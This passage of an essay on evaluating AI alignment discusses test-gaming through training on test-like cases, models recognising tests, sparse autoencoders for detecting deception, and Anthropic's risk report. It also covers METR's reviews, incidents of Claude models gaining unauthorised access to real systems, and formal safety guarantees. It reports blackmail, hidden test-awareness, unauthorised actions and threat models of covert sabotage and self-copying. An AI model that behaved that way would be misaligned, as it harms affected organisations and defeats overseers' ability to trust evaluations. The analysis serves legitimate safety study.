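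A separate automated audit, which looked for many other kinds of misbehaviour, provided the more important comparison. The models trained on test-like dilemmas showed no improvement on it, while the model trained on giving advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and his co-authors warned that training on test-like cases can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". A developer who does this gets a good score that is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

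Anthropic had already released two models with some of this test-like training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not have that training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, it scored 0% on a test of misalignment, but 8% after researchers weakened its internal representation of being in a test.

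The advice data worked largely because of the quality of the answers. Claude drafted them, then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how the model should behave and why. Skipping the rewriting raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, while skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised it only to 2%.

Other broad kinds of training also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later training by reward. The model also improved faster when some of its training conversations listed software tools it didn't need, perhaps because this made the conversations look more like an agent's work.

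An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) helps explain why good examples alone teach so little. They had two models read documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The models adopted different values. The same examples are therefore compatible with more than one set of values, and a test that resembles the examples may not reveal which set a model has learned.

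Direct training on tests sometimes carries over better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training for ten known problems, including deception and flattery of users. The agents worked on one problem at a time, repeatedly proposing a method, training a model for about half an hour and checking the results on public tests. For all ten problems, the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not worked with and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, devised less effective methods.

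Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that one of the ten problems was violating people's privacy, for which the agents worked with three public tests. Several different tests of one problem are harder to pass with a narrow trick than a single scenario is, which may partly explain why these gains carried over. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that researchers already knew how to measure, so their success is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour for which nobody has yet written a test.

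Kutasov and his co-authors were similarly careful about Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail test and the tests that accompanied it. They wrote that these results did not guarantee safety, and that they could not rule out situations in which the model would take harmful actions on its own.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and in the first three incidents a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security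 and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the training methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so the models in these incidents had probably been trained with them too.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote more broadly in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results of Kutasov and his co-authors, who found training that carried over from one set of situations to some others, mostly in older and smaller models, but did not fully understand why it worked. Developers who cannot explain why training generalises will have trouble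 predicting which situations it will carry over to.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller system that tries to rewrite each list as a combination of a few meaningful parts:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

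Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. There may be many thousands of patterns, but nearly all the f's are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or *feature*, would correspond to one concept, such as a city or an intention to deceive, which would let them see what a model was representing.

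An autoencoder is trained to reproduce a model's activations accurately using few features. Neither goal requires the features to match human concepts. For instance, if two concepts nearly always occur together, a single feature for the pair can reproduce the activations almost as well as two separate ones. An autoencoder can therefore do well by the usual measures and still give a misleading picture of the model.

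In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. They compared this approach with a *linear probe*, a much older method that takes little compute. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The probes did better, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and similar work elsewhere.

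*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same experience with several other tasks. Autoencoders at first seemed promising for spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but simple methods did about as well. In an informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results". The advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard to find a strong method for comparison. They found this discouraging because they had wanted autoencoders to outperform the simpler methods.

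A fair comparison on a practical task was enough to change people's minds, without any attacker being involved. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most earlier studies had measured things like how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the activations, and few had carefully compared its usefulness with that of standard methods.

Some researchers worked on both studies, and they were specialists in the technique who had hoped it would work. A leading conference published the paper by Kantamneni and his co-authors even though it mainly reported a negative result. Sweeney's early attacks on anonymised data had not been received as well. Researchers could probably also change course more easily because using sparse autoencoders didn't legally exempt a company from regulation.

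In December 2025 Smith, Nanda and colleagues described a wider change at DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards methods that helped with particular safety problems. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has made a similar move, but mainly because of new needs. More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss the causes of its misbehaviour.

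Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite both sets of negative results. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described autoencoders as "a valuable tool".

An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder to look for deception needs to know how many concepts it misses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features, so that the results could be checked. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features than this data. But if the figure is roughly right for real models, an auditor who finds no feature for deception has learned very little about whether the model is deceptive.

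Kantamneni later helped develop a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. This time the researchers compared the tool with alternatives on a practical task, in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it.

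Anthropic also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test but its text did not mention this. The training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activations. It does not directly reward accuracy, so a fluent description may still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

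## What AI developers and outside reviewers claim, and on what grounds

In 2006, Netflix told the public that its file of film ratings contained no customer information that needed protecting. AI developers seldom describe their safety techniques so confidently. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI names three ways of checking a model: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It explains where each falls short and discusses the problem of models that can tell when they are being tested.

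In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed monitoring and access controls that would limit the damage even if training failed and a model was misaligned. OpenAI calls its own version of this approach "defense in depth" in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Users could sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

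Surveys provide less evidence about confidence in particular techniques, because most of their questions have been about the effects of AI as a whole. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A respondent could trust alignment training completely and still give that answer, for instance because they feared that people would misuse obedient models.

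Ohm found that users of anonymisation believed the technique simply works. AI developers show little sign of believing this about their own methods, but a developer that admits its methods are imperfect still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Any overconfidence is more likely to show in that decision and the evidence for it.

### Anthropic's argument for "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out such a decision over 186 pages. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model, "Model 2". Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February. It raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

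Anthropic divided the risk according to whether anyone already knew of the misalignment and how widely it would show. *Pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = probability that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Anthropic gave its estimates in words:

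| Kind of misalignment | How serious before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Most of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. The company had seen no severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models or in its tests, but that is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have shown noticeable signs of it.

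Suppose there was a 10% chance, before any monitoring, that a model was severely misaligned. Monitoring records that show no problems would lower that chance to about 0.6% if monitoring would catch such a model 95% of the time. The same records would lower it only to about 8% if the model could hide well enough that monitoring would catch it 20% of the time.

To support the claim about covert capabilities, Anthropic tested whether its models could reason without writing the reasoning down, disguise their actions, or misbehave only at well-chosen moments. The models did these things badly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objected that a model with strong covert capabilities might also hide them from these tests. He still thought Anthropic's claim was probably true for now, partly because researchers can check a model's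 activations for signs that it knows it is being tested.

Anthropic acknowledged the weakness. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they get bigger. It also conceded that if this claim failed, many of its other claims would too.

Mowshowitz disagreed more firmly about the list of threats. Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. It argued that this list was sufficient. Mowshowitz found the list useful but objected that ruling out eight dangers does not rule out the rest. American health privacy rules have a similar gap, because a hospital can remove all eighteen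 listed identifiers and still leave a distinctive series of laboratory results.

### What METR accepted

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

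Their review was "relatively lightweight", in their own words, and they based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. But METR had reached similar verdicts before:

- In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk from the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
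- For Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found several supporting claims weak, and relied partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident.
- In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not do such work.

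The poor quality of Anthropic's survey matters more for later models than for judging whether Opus 4.6 was safe to use. If a method reaches the right answer for reasons unrelated to the risk, it may give the same answer when the risk has risen.

The reason METR did accept will also weaken as models improve, even if the safeguards don't change. Pseudonymous posts similarly stayed the same while language models made it easy to identify their writers.

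There are already signs of such a change. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross that threshold and still be bad at deception, which takes different skills. Even so, as developers lose the argument that their models are too weak to do much harm, they will need better evidence that the models are well behaved.

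### Incidents that nobody noticed

METR's remark about weeks of use without a major incident looks less reassuring given what Anthropic found later. The three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported in July came from a search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR.

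This happened in a test before release, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about the model in use. But it shows that an AI model could break into another organisation's systems without its developer noticing for seven months. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had argued its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, yet it found these incidents only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

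The company then did a much more thorough search, scanning 481 million records for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is far better evidence than the earlier lack of reports, but a search for internet access would not find a model that had quietly done poor work on safety research.

Anthropic also rated the harm from known misalignment before studying a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

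Safeguards can also fail because nobody switched them on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate the models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype, but that work could not have revealed that the classifiers were off for these contractors, just as mathematical work on the cipher AES could not reveal that a server leaked its key through timing.

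### Who gains from a low rating

Outsiders know the classifiers were missing because Anthropic said so in its own report. In September, OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from the Census Bureau, few holders of anonymised data were as open as these companies.

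The companies still have strong commercial reasons to consider their models safe, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October. Its account of the cybersecurity incidents varied with the audience. In August it blamed them on poor security and two faults in the models. In an earlier letter to Congress, which it has since walked back, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this example from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company.

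Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. In reply, he listed safety measures that had cost it money, including strict biological safeguards and support for a California AI law. He argued that a company has far more influence on the industry's standards if it also builds leading models. That argument may be true, but it gives Anthropic a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep building them.

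Calvin also objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Because a high rating would no longer oblige Anthropic to stop, the company now has less reason to understate the risk in its ratings, but the ratings also protect the public less.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for such choices and accepts that many of them required substantial sacrifices. He thinks its safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. In his view, the company looks very good if its approaches can solve the problems of AI safety, but the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what those approaches can solve.

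Outside reviewers could help settle such disputes if people trusted them. Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties could not audit a client, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

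METR called the report far from adequate, which suggests that it is not merely being polite. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, although it removed nothing. The terms have since improved. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports on a Japanese news site that in October six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

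Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, and used it on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the reviewers' judgment. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper had the same problem when the Census Bureau released only summaries of its attack.

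Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the main problem is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. She therefore wants reviewers to produce and publish more evidence before anyone relies on them to certify that a company is safe.

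### A differential privacy for AI

Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues ended the run of repairs in privacy research, at least in theory, by defining a property and proving that some procedures had it. Several researchers have hoped to do the same for AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a system with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
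- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

If an AI controlled a power grid, the specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Engineers have good equations for how the frequency responds when a power station switches on. The verifier would try to prove that the AI's decisions keep the frequency within those limits, or that the chance of leaving them is below some small number. ARIA, a British government research agency, backed a £59 million programme based on this approach.

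The strongest argument for such proofs is that they cover every situation within their assumptions, including attacks that no one has invented. A fixed test covers only the situations somebody thought to include, and a model may recognise it as a test.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that accounts for uncertainty about the world model. The guardrail considers the theories of the world that remain plausible given the data, and blocks an action if a cautious one among them assigns too high a probability to harm. The mathematics bounds the probability of violating "a given safety specification", so somebody still has to supply the specification.

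The main obstacle to such proofs is that nobody knows how to write "does not help anyone build a biological weapon" as a mathematical condition on a model's answers, because the same fact about bacteria may help a doctor or a terrorist. "Behaves as its developers intend" is even harder to write this way. Andrew Dickson added in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the description of the world it starts from. AI models have since become much better at mathematics, which makes proofs easier to find but does not settle what they should prove.

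Researchers have already proved some precisely stated properties of AI systems, in one case using differential privacy itself. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019), Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues added random noise inside an image-recognition model so that no small change to an image could alter its answers much. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result, and they limited the effect of pixels in the same way.

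Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter improved the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the share of copies that get the most common answer, and q the share that get the runner-up. No attacker can change the answer by altering the picture by less than

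R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

With σ at 0.5, p at 90% and q at 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. An attacker who spread the permitted change evenly could alter each value by about 0.0016, less than half of one step on an ordinary screen with 256 levels of brightness. Unlike the defences that failed in 2018, the guarantee holds against every attack up to that size. But a person would still recognise the cat if the picture were turned on its side, and the guarantee doesn't cover that change.

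Differential privacy also succeeded only because Dwork and her colleagues replaced Tore Dalenius's impossible goal with a narrower one. AI researchers may likewise have to give up proving that a model is aligned and look for narrower properties that are still useful.

Proving things about the computer systems around a model is more promising than proving things about its intentions. Engineers can specify exactly which machines a test environment may contact, and software can check a network's settings against that rule. All four incidents that Anthropic found began with a faulty setting that connected a test to the internet, so such a check might have prevented them. It would not have prevented the incident at the AI Security Institute, because the testers there had allowed the connection.
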